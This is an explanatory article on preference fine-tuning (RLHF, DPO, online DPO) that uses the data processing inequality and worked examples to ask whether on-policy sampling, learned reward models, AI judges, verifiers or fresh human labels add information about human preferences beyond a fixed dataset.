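# Can on-policy sampling or a learned reward model create information that a static preference dataset lacks?

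## What are a preference dataset, a reward model and on-policy sampling?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people choose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a second network to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the recorded choices without a scoring network. Both methods can start from the same model and the same recorded choices, in which case any difference in the results has to come from how each method uses those choices.

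### One post, two summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he doesn't know what to bring or what to do there.

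The post is the prompt, x, and A and B are two of the summaries that models wrote for it. In summary A, the man is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. Summary B leaves out the girl but mentions that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. Stiennon and colleagues wanted labellers to favour the summary that better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. Suppose a labeller picks B.

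The preference dataset gains one row containing the post, B as the preferred completion and A as the rejected one. The row doesn't record the reason for the choice or how close it was. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even when annotators give graded scores, developers most often reduce them to a winner and a loser. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. The summaries came from several sources, including earlier versions of the model and the people who wrote the posts.

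### The policy and its reference

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole completion y:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the language model in training. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over completions.

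A policy can generate a summary, but DPO depends on its ability to assign a probability to a summary that somebody else wrote, including one the policy would almost never generate itself.

The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts. Stiennon and colleagues used a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

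People disagree about which of two summaries is better. On a subset of their comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Because of this disagreement, any account of the labels has to treat them as partly random.

The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every completion has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring B to A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

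P(B preferred to A | x) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If B has a reward of 1.5 and A has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose B about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Adding 100 to both rewards changes none of these figures, so pairwise data identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). From comparisons alone, nobody can tell whether A and B are both good summaries or both bad ones.

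The model also makes the strong assumption that a single reward function underlies all the labels. If most people prefer B to A, most prefer A to a third summary C, and most prefer C to B, no assignment of rewards can reproduce those majorities. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the assumption is unreasonable when a dataset pools many raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis. Most of the field also adopts it, because it works well enough in practice.

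### RLHF: fit a reward model, then train against it

RLHF starts by estimating the hidden rewards. Developers copy the language model and replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. This network, called the reward model, takes the post and one complete summary as input and outputs a score for the whole.

Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network's scores in place of the true rewards, gives high probability to the choices people made. For the row about the beach, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

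−log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

Suppose the network at first scores A half a point above B. It then gives the labeller's choice, B, a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has moved B one point above A, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Minimising the sum of these losses over all the rows is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with a very large network supplying the features. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

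The trained reward model gives a numerical score to any summary of any post, even a summary no person has seen, so it can be used to train the policy on new summaries. The policy generates a summary of the beach post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring summaries more probable and those of low-scoring summaries less probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. On-policy sampling means generating training completions from the policy being trained.

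Left to chase the score alone, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over completions y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If A and B were the only possible summaries and the reference policy wrote each half the time, a policy that did the same would have a divergence of 0. One that wrote B 80% of the time would have a divergence of 0.19, and one that always wrote B would have 0.69. With more possible completions, the divergence has no upper limit, and it grows large whenever the policy often writes something that the reference policy would hardly ever write.

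The full objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model trained.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

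π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. In the two-summary example, if B's reward is one point higher and β = 1, the best policy writes B 73% of the time. Halving β raises this to 88%.

In practice, Z(x) can't be computed because it is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 summaries of 48 tokens. Developers also can't simply differentiate the objective, because the policy picks discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error, but it requires a lot of memory. PPO, for example, keeps four large networks in memory at once (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a network that predicts future reward).

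### DPO: let the policy be the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues read the same solution backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy also determines the rewards for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the post but is the same for every summary of it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same post, so Z(x) cancels. Anyone with both policies' probabilities for a completion can compute the remaining score, which is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. This score is the implicit reward model, and it explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

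DPO puts these implicit rewards into the same loss that RLHF uses for its explicit reward model:

−log σ( β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] − β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0 and the predicted chance of the labeller choosing B is 50%. If β is 0.1 and, after some updates, the log-probability of B has risen by 4 and that of A has fallen by 6, the log-ratios differ by 10. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction is again 73%. Each update raises the probability of B and lowers that of A. The update's weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as B's implicit reward rises further above A's.

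Direct preference optimization (DPO) resembles ordinary supervised training. It uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text while it trains. DPO is offline because the preference dataset is fixed before training begins.

The loss depends only on the gap, so it would be just as low if the log-probability of B had fallen by 2 and that of A by 12. Lambert says that both tend to fall in practice. The lost probability then goes to other summaries of the post, which nobody has compared.

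### Online DPO

During training, the policy's summaries differ from those in the dataset. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes. Often a different model generated the dataset, so the summaries differ from the first step. Even if the reference policy generated every summary in it, the policy being trained moves away from the reference policy with each update.

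Their remedy, online DPO, keeps the DPO loss but trains on newly collected data. At each step, the current policy writes two completions for a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the policy takes one DPO update on that pair. The update treats the completions and the label as given, as if they had come from a static dataset.

Swamy and colleagues use a version of online DPO with a reward model as the annotator. For every prompt in the preference dataset, they sample 25 completions from the policy and rank them by reward model score. They keep the top completion as the preferred one and the bottom completion as the rejected one, and discard the other 23. They then run DPO on these pairs, with the policy that generated them as the reference. For the beach post, this produces 25 new summaries and one new row of data, none of it read by a person. Experimenters can use the same loss,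 optimiser and settings for offline and online DPO, so that only the training pairs differ.

### Who judges the new samples?

The word "online" covers two procedures that have to be kept apart, because they differ in where the labels come from.

Stiennon and colleagues could send their policy's new summaries to human labellers, add the labellers' answers to the dataset, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) formally describe the same loop in *RLHF Workflow*: sample a prompt and two responses, ask a person which response they prefer, and add the result to the dataset. These fresh labels are new judgements from outside the existing dataset.

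Dong and colleagues could not afford that many human judgements, so they fitted a model to existing preference data and used it to label the new samples. They liken this to semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest. The new labels are imputed, meaning that the model predicts the judgement on each new sample from judgements of older ones.

Labels from a machine can be fresh too. Guo and colleagues used a large language model, much bigger than the one in training, as their annotator, and only prompted it to choose. Its choices don't derive from the preference dataset, so they count as fresh. Whether a label is fresh also depends on which dataset one has in mind. Dong and colleagues fitted their labelling model to a broad mixture of public datasets, so for someone who holds only one of them, the model's labels also carry other people's judgements.

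It is unsurprising if online training with fresh labels beats offline training, because the policy learns from additional human, or at least outside, judgments. It is more puzzling that online training often beats DPO when a reward model fitted to the same rows that DPO uses imputes the labels. Everything the reward model contains about human preferences, beyond what was in the starting model, came from those rows, and fitting it can only lose some of their information. The policy's new samples add no human judgments. DPO, which trains the policy directly on the rows, should therefore do at least as well.

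## Why can processing a dataset never add information about what people prefer?

The claim that a reward model and on-policy samples add no information to a preference dataset rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Its proof takes four lines, but it is harder to decide what the theorem implies for a real training run.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

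H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. A particular value of Y can still increase uncertainty about X, as an example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* shows. Two fair coins are tossed, and X is 1 if at least one lands heads and 0 otherwise. X is 1 three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Seeing the first coin land tails raises the uncertainty about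 X to one bit, while seeing it land heads removes all uncertainty. The average over both cases is half a bit, so the first coin still provides information about X.

We can apply this to preferences by treating what people prefer as a random variable θ, whose probabilities describe what someone would believe before reading any labels. A pretrained language model already reflects a good deal about human taste. Both training routes start from the same model, so we can treat it and the prompts as background and count only the bits that the labels add.

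### The pipeline as a Markov chain

Three variables form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, when Z depends on X only through Y:

p(x, y, z) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p(z | y)

Xie's *Lecture 4* gives the example of a bit X that noise may flip to produce Y, which noise may flip again to produce Z. Learning X doesn't help anyone who already knows Y to predict Z.

RLHF with imputed labels has the same shape:

true preferences θ → dataset D → reward model R → scored samples S → policy π

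Once the labels are in, developers ask nobody anything further. For DPO the chain is shorter, θ → D → π.

The longer chain is a simplification, because the policy that writes the samples may itself have learned from the dataset, as when Swamy and colleagues run online DPO on a policy already trained with offline DPO. Some information then reaches the samples without passing through the reward model. But everything after D still comes from D, the starting model and some random numbers, so θ → D → (R, S, π) is a Markov chain, which is all the argument needs. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call such a procedure "information-closed". It would no longer be closed if a new sample received a fresh label.

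### The inequality and its proof

The data processing inequality states that if θ → D → R is a Markov chain, then

I(θ; R) ≤ I(θ; D)

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information: what two variables together reveal about θ equals what the first reveals, plus whatever the second adds for someone who already has the first. Applying the rule to D and R in both orders gives

I(θ; D, R) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; R | D)

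I(θ; D, R) = I(θ; R) + I(θ; D | R)

The term I(θ; R | D) is zero, because someone who holds the dataset learns nothing more about θ from a reward model fitted to it. That is the Markov property. Equating the two right-hand sides leaves

I(θ; R) = I(θ; D) − I(θ; D | R)

The last term is how much someone who has only the reward model could still learn about θ from the dataset. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Repeating this step along the chain gives I(θ; π) ≤ I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; R) ≤ I(θ; D). If the samples come from a policy already trained on D, only the outer bound, I(θ; π) ≤ I(θ; D), is certain.

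Nothing in the proof depends on the size of the network, the loss function or the number of samples.

### One bit, two errors and a hundred samples

Suppose the only unknown is whether people prefer detailed summaries, like B in the beach example, or plain ones, like A, and that both are equally likely. We then start with one bit of uncertainty. A labeller compares A with B and has a 90% chance of picking the kind people prefer. After we see the label, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, the entropy of a 90/10 coin flip, so the label carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the preference.

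Now fit a reward model to this label, and suppose that the fitting goes wrong 10% of the time, so that the model learns the opposite of what the label indicated. The reward model is wrong about people when exactly one of the two errors occurs, since two errors cancel:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

An 82/18 coin has an entropy of 0.68 bits, which leaves 0.32 bits. A sharper version of the theorem, which MIT OpenCourseWare lists as a strong data processing inequality, applies to this kind of noise. Flipping a bit with probability δ preserves at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information it carried. With δ = 0.1, that fraction is 64%, which limits the reward model to 0.34 bits, just above the actual 0.32 bits.

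Next, the policy writes a hundred new pairs of summaries, one detailed and one plain in each, and the reward model labels them all. If it has learned that people like detail, it picks the detailed summary every time. The hundred labels repeat one conclusion, which still has an 18% chance of being wrong, so together they carry 0.32 bits, the same as the first label alone. A learner that treated them as independent judgements would be almost certain of its answer but wrong nearly one time in five. If a hundred people each erred independently 18% of the time, their majority would be wrong less than once in a billion.

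Extra samples can help if the reward model's errors are independent. Suppose it has stored the label correctly but has a 10% chance of misreporting it each time it scores the pair. One imputed label still carries 0.32 bits, but a hundred carry nearly 0.53, because a majority vote removes the reward model's errors. The vote cannot remove the labeller's own error, so the total never exceeds 0.53 bits.

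### Why random sampling does not help

Sampling a hundred new summaries creates information in one sense, because the summaries contain many bits that no label contained. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) says that a noisy channel generates information whenever one message can turn into several different ones, but that the new information is irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain. Sampling therefore increases the entropy of the text without increasing its mutual information with people's preferences.

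To see why, follow Li and colleagues and collect every random number that training uses (for sampling tokens, shuffling data and so on) into one variable, U. The trained policy is then a fixed function of D and U, so it can't contain more about θ than the two of them together:

I(θ; D, U) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; U | D)

The second term is zero as long as the random numbers reveal nothing about preferences to someone who already has the dataset. An ordinary random number generator meets this condition.

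U can add information even if it is independent of θ. If U recorded whether the labeller had made a mistake, it would be useless on its own for guessing which kind of summary people like, since mistakes are equally common either way. Combined with the label, it would reveal the preference exactly, raising the information from 0.53 bits to 1. Random numbers would therefore help if they were correlated with the preferences or with the errors in the labels, but a sampler cannot acquire either correlation without somebody who knows the answers.

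### When processing loses nothing

The proof shows that the inequality becomes an equality exactly when I(θ; D | R) is zero, meaning that someone who has the processed version can learn nothing more about θ from the original. Statisticians call such a processed version a sufficient statistic. Xie gives the standard example of a bent coin with an unknown chance of heads. Once the number of heads in a series of tosses is fixed, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the coin's bias, so the count contains everything the tosses reveal about the bias.

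Under the Bradley-Terry model, if we know which pairs were compared, each item's total number of wins contains everything the results can tell us about the rewards. Suppose three summaries are compared, each pair once. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. If all three results are reversed, each still has one win. The model gives these two outcomes the same probability whatever the rewards are, because the differences in reward around the loop add up to zero. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to Bühlmann and Huber (1963) a derivation of the model from the requirement that the win totals be a sufficient statistic for the items' strengths.

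This only works if the Bradley-Terry model is true. If majority preferences run in a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the direction of the loop is a fact about what people prefer. Win totals erase it, as does any set of scalar rewards. A processing step can therefore keep all the information about the rewards a model assumes and still discard something about what people prefer. Neural reward models aren't guaranteed to keep even all the information about those rewards.

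### The argument that on-policy data are redundant

Swamy and colleagues use the inequality to argue against the idea that on-policy samples have value in themselves, a conclusion they attribute to Tang and colleagues (2024). An imputed label is not new feedback from a person, and sampling from the policy cannot produce what Swamy and colleagues call "bona fide human preferences". On-policy samples can appear valuable in themselves because feedback on what the policy writes seems more useful than feedback on other models' summaries.

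In their ICLR 2026 submission, Swamy and colleagues add that offline methods can draw on the same base model, and that generating text provides no observations of a real environment. A robot that tries a new movement collects data on how the floor responds, whereas appending a token to a text has a result that is fully known once the token is chosen.

Because the consequences of each token are known in advance, soft value iteration could in theory compute the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. It works backwards from finished texts. Its simplest form replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy with a bonus for variety. In this form, the value of a finished text is its reward, and the value of an unfinished text is the logarithm of the sum of e^value over all its one-token continuations. The policy chooses each continuation with probability proportional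 to e^value.

Suppose a language has two tokens, u and v, and every text is exactly two tokens long. The text uu has a reward of 1, and the other three have a reward of 0. The value after a first u is ln(e + 1) = 1.31, and after a first v it is ln(1 + 1) = 0.69. The policy therefore starts with u 65% of the time and follows it with another u 73% of the time, so it produces uu with a probability of about 48%. This matches the exact solution, e / (e + 3), and the calculation used no random numbers.

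For real summaries, the same calculation is as impractical as computing Z(x), because both have to cover every possible completion. The remark is right about information, since the reward model and the reference policy already determine the answer and sampling approximates it. But it is weak evidence that samples lack practical value, because nobody can run the exact calculation.

### What the inequality leaves open

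DPO takes fewer steps than online training but can still lose more information, because the inequality limits both methods to I(θ; D) but doesn't determine how close either gets to that limit. In the one-bit example, suppose DPO learns less accurately than the reward model and misreads the label 30% of the time. Its total error is then 34%, and its policy carries 0.08 bits, while an online policy that faithfully follows the reward model keeps 0.32. Both figures are below the limit of 0.53.

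With 25 independent labels instead of one, the dataset would contain almost the whole bit, and even an inefficient learner might recover most of it. The theorem holds at every dataset size, so it doesn't determine which route needs fewer comparisons to reach a given quality.

The gap in the reasoning is easier to see when the theorem is stated in terms of losses instead of bits. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) starts from the result that adding noise to an observation cannot reduce the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve, because anyone with the original observation can add the noise and then do what they would have done with the noisy version. Similarly, anyone with a preference dataset can fit a reward model, sample from the policy and train on the scores. Online training is therefore one way of using the dataset, so the best use of the dataset is trivially at least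 as good as online training. The theorem gives no reason to think that DPO is the best use.

Van Rooyen extends the result to decision-makers who may use only certain rules, such as fair ones. The extension requires that if a rule is permitted on the noisy data, then adding the noise to the original data and applying that rule is also permitted. A single run of DPO doesn't meet this requirement because it can't first fit a reward model and then sample. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work.

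Mutual information is also a poor measure of whether people like a policy's output. A labeller who is wrong 90% of the time supplies the same 0.53 bits as one who is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knows the error rate can reverse the answers. Similarly, a policy that always writes the kind of summary people dislike carries as much information about their taste as one that always writes the kind they like.

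Mutual information also doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. Any one-to-one transformation leaves it unchanged, so a dataset encrypted with a public key keeps all its information about what people prefer, although nobody without the private key could train on it in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents the apparent uselessness of synthetic data as a paradox for this reason, and proposes a different measure for learners with limited computing power.

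Finally, a cap on the whole pipeline is compatible with a policy that learns a great deal during online training. For one round of training on a reward model's scores, a bound from Li and colleagues becomes

I(θ; next policy) ≤ I(θ; current policy) + I(θ; R | current policy)

The last term is the information that the reward model contains and the current policy lacks. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model contains no information from the labels, so in the one-bit example it can go from 0 to 0.32 bits. A policy already trained with DPO can also gain information if the reward model learned something from the labels that the policy did not.

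Without a fixed reward model or any other separate judge, the last term is zero, and a model that trains only on its own output can at best keep the information it already has about what people prefer. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It rejected more of the same answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. The inequality permits such a decline but does not require it, and a falling acceptance rate does not show how many bits the judge lost.

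## Where can outside information enter the training loop?

In the example with one label, the limit of 0.53 bits holds only while that label is the sole new evidence about what people prefer. Li and colleagues extend the inequality to training that also uses an outside signal, which we can call E. It might be a new human label, another model's verdict or the result of running a program. The trained policy then depends on the dataset, the signal and some random numbers, so the data processing inequality applies to D and E together:

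I(θ; π) ≤ I(θ; D, E) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; E | D)

The last term measures how much the signal adds to the dataset's information about θ. If it is zero, the loop is information-closed and the limit does not change. If it is positive, the limit rises by that amount, and Li and colleagues call the loop "information-open".

Suppose a second labeller, also right 90% of the time and making mistakes independently of the first, compares another detailed summary with a plain one. The two labels together carry 0.74 bits, so the second adds 0.21 bits. The second label adds less than the first because some of its information is already in the first.

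Li and colleagues' verbal definition of an external signal is looser than their formula. The signal must influence which outputs training reinforces, and it must not depend only on the model's current outputs. They count frozen judges as an example. A reward model fitted to D and then frozen meets this description, yet I(θ; R | D) is zero. Although the reward model is separate from the policy, it provides no information beyond what the labels in D already contained.

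### Closed loops and model collapse

Freezing a judge still has a purpose, because a judge trained on its own verdicts can drift. Li and colleagues trained one this way. Without written criteria, it had to work out from each conversation what the user wanted, such as a short reply or a particular format, and decide whether the answer complied. It moved towards rejecting nearly everything, even though its critiques looked reasonable in any single round. Li and colleagues mention this as ongoing work and give no figures, so it is only an illustration.

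Researchers have studied a similar failure, called model collapse, in text and image generators, which tend to get worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. Estimating an average shows why. If we use 100 real measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, the estimate has an error variance of 0.01. If we then discard those measurements, generate 100 artificial ones around the estimate with the same noise variance, and estimate again, the new estimate includes the old error and adds another 0.01 of variance. After ten such rounds, the error variance is 0.11. Generating 200 artificial measurements in the first round and doubling the number each time would keep the total below 0.02, but no number of them could bring it below the original 0.01.

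Mixing in real data slows or stops the decline. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work showing that real data stabilises retraining, and that performance gets progressively worse without enough fresh real data. Reusing the same 100 real measurements every round only prevents losses, whereas new measurements also raise the limit.

Yi and colleagues studied another remedy, a verifier that accepts or rejects each artificial example before retraining. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The verifier, a second network, scored how real each image looked, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. The best generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from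 real images, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. Verifiers trained on fewer real images helped less, and the weakest could make the generator worse.

The improvement came from the strong judge, which had trained on 59,500 real images that the generator lacked and passed on some of their information through its verdicts. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which a verified subset of synthetic data beat the full human-written dataset. The inequality allows this if the verifier has information from other sources.

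In the linear model that Yi and colleagues analyse, repeated filtering pulls the estimate towards the verifier's own estimate. A slightly biased verifier helps at first by removing noise, but later its bias dominates and the estimate stops improving or gets worse. Something similar should happen in RLHF with imputed labels, where the policy moves towards outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The parallel is loose, because Yi and colleagues study accepting and rejecting examples, not maximising a score.

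Closed loops don't always collapse. When Yi and colleagues retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds without filtering them, its score stayed near its starting value. The model always chose the most probable next token, which may have left little sampling noise to accumulate. Keeping only the 12.5% of summaries that best matched the human-written references raised the score, but those references were outside information.

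### Asking people about new samples

The most direct way to bring outside information into the loop is to ask people to judge the policy's new samples. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a periodic version of this, which retrains the reward model and the policy from the original model after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the comparisons collected so far. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining, so the paper's own algorithm adjusts both networks after every 64 comparisons instead of starting again.

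How much a new label adds depends on the question asked. In the one-bit example, a choice between two equally detailed summaries reveals nothing about whether people like detail, however careful the labeller is. According to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), randomly chosen pairs often produce such redundant comparisons when labels are scarce. Developers who collect the whole dataset in advance also can't use early answers to choose later questions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this wastes expensive human feedback.

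On-policy sampling helps by supplying pairs of answers that a labeller could compare. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues sample 16 answers from the current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs. Their reward model has 100 small output networks on top of a shared body, each with different random starting weights. Each network predicts the probability that the labeller will choose the first answer in a pair. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which these predictions vary most.

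This rule distinguishes uncertainty that more labels could reduce from noise. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the labeller's answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

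Starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match "offline RLHF" trained on 200,000. Only the label collection in that baseline is offline. The baseline fits a reward model to comparisons of the original model's answers, then trains the policy on its own samples, scored by the reward model. This is online training with imputed labels, so the experiment shows how much fresh labels can add to a pipeline that already samples on-policy.

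Asghari and colleagues' algorithm still did much better than the baseline when it used random pairs from the 16 answers, so the choice of pairs explains at most part of the tenfold saving. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, rather than people, supplied the choices and judged the final policies. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real people's choices may not. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

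Asghari and colleagues found the reward model useful even with fresh labels. After each batch of 64 choices, their online algorithm trains the policy on up to 256 pairs, all scored by the reward model, most of which the simulated labeller never judged. They also tried updating the policy directly from the fresh choices, without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on the baseline but fell well short of the algorithm with a reward model. Both algorithms received fresh labels, so access to outside information doesn't explain the difference.

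### Judgements from another model

A language model is a cheaper judge than a person. When Guo and colleagues used one for online DPO, human raters preferred the resulting summaries 64% of the time and those from offline DPO 8% of the time, with ties making up the rest. But the two methods also learned from different labels. Offline DPO used existing human labels, while online DPO used judgments from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, so the result can't show how much on-policy sampling contributed by itself.

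Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that the judge is an outside source of information. When they instructed it to prefer shorter answers, the average length of the policy's answers fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, while the answers remained better than the starting model's. The developers' preference for brevity reached the policy through the judge's prompt, not the preference dataset.

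Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such improvements. Developers commonly had one model, such as GPT-3.5, write answers for the policy to imitate, and then had a stronger one, such as GPT-4, judge the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning. Sharma et al. attribute virtually all of the improvement in the second stage to the judge being stronger than the model that wrote the answers. A policy that only imitated GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-stage pipelines. The gains in these pipelines therefore depended on the stronger model's knowledge, and reinforcement learning was only one way to pass it on.

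An inconsistent judge can still supply a useful signal. Li and colleagues had an AI judge check 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each. All 16 checks agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the answers. Training on the judge's verdicts still produced a policy that did well on unfamiliar tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to random errors cancelling out. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge on the median score from several leading models. The median reduces the errors peculiar to one model but keeps any error that most of them share.

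Since strong judges are expensive, developers can also use a few of their verdicts to guide a weaker judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for research experiments, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 comments on a limited number of them. Haiku 4.5 also acts as the reward model, guided by those comments. The comments supply new information from Opus 4.5, and Haiku 4.5's scores apply it to more plans without adding to it.

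### Proof checkers and unit tests

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against a set of tests. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Such a check provides some ordinary outside information. A known solution comes from whoever solved the problem, and a set of tests records what somebody wanted the program to do. Running the tests and checking a proof line by line are both computation. Someone with the program, the tests and unlimited time could predict every result, so they would gain no information from the verdict in the strict sense of mutual information. Li and colleagues nevertheless count proof checkers as external signals. This makes sense for a real model, which can't predict most verdicts, but it goes beyond what their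 formula measures.

Li and colleagues also compare how much information different checks provide about a model's answer. If the model is right about half the time, learning whether its answer is correct provides about one bit. If the model instead picks at random from 1,000 equally good answers and the check accepts only one reference answer, the result is almost always "no match" and provides about 0.01 bits. They use this difference to explain why training on correctness generalises better than imitating reference answers. The comparison somewhat understates the information in imitation, which shows the model the whole reference answer and not just whether its own answer matched.

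A test can establish that a program sorts a list, but not whether a summary of the beach post should mention that the man is nervous. For such questions, developers can give an AI judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, and combine its verdicts into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward then depends strongly on the judge's quality.

### What laboratories combine

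Recent training pipelines mix several of these signals. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from simple imitation towards multi-stage training that can include preference data, online reinforcement learning, verifiers and teacher models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites 2026 work from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi on rewarding qualities such as style, consistency or length alongside correctness. Li and colleagues cite Xiaomi's 2026 work for testing AI agents' output in isolated software environments and for having a teacher model judge the student's own samples.

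In a 2026 design from Anthropic, one agent proposes solutions and a separate, fixed evaluator judges them. This worked much better than having the same model do both jobs, though the system was for running agents, not training them. Google DeepMind has experimented with actively chosen comparisons, but those experiments don't establish that Google trains its released models that way.

The success of a released model is poor evidence about closed loops because developers use so many training signals. If they used human labels, unit tests and a stronger judge, the policy learned from far more than one preference dataset.

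### Preference data that only the reward model uses

Outside information can also enter an experiment less visibly, through the reward model's training data. Swamy and colleagues observe that the best available reward models are often trained on a wider range of comparisons than developers use for offline training. Dong and colleagues, for example, fitted their labelling model to a mixture of public datasets. The extra comparisons, D′, raise the limit by I(θ; D′ | D), so a fair test would also give them to DPO.

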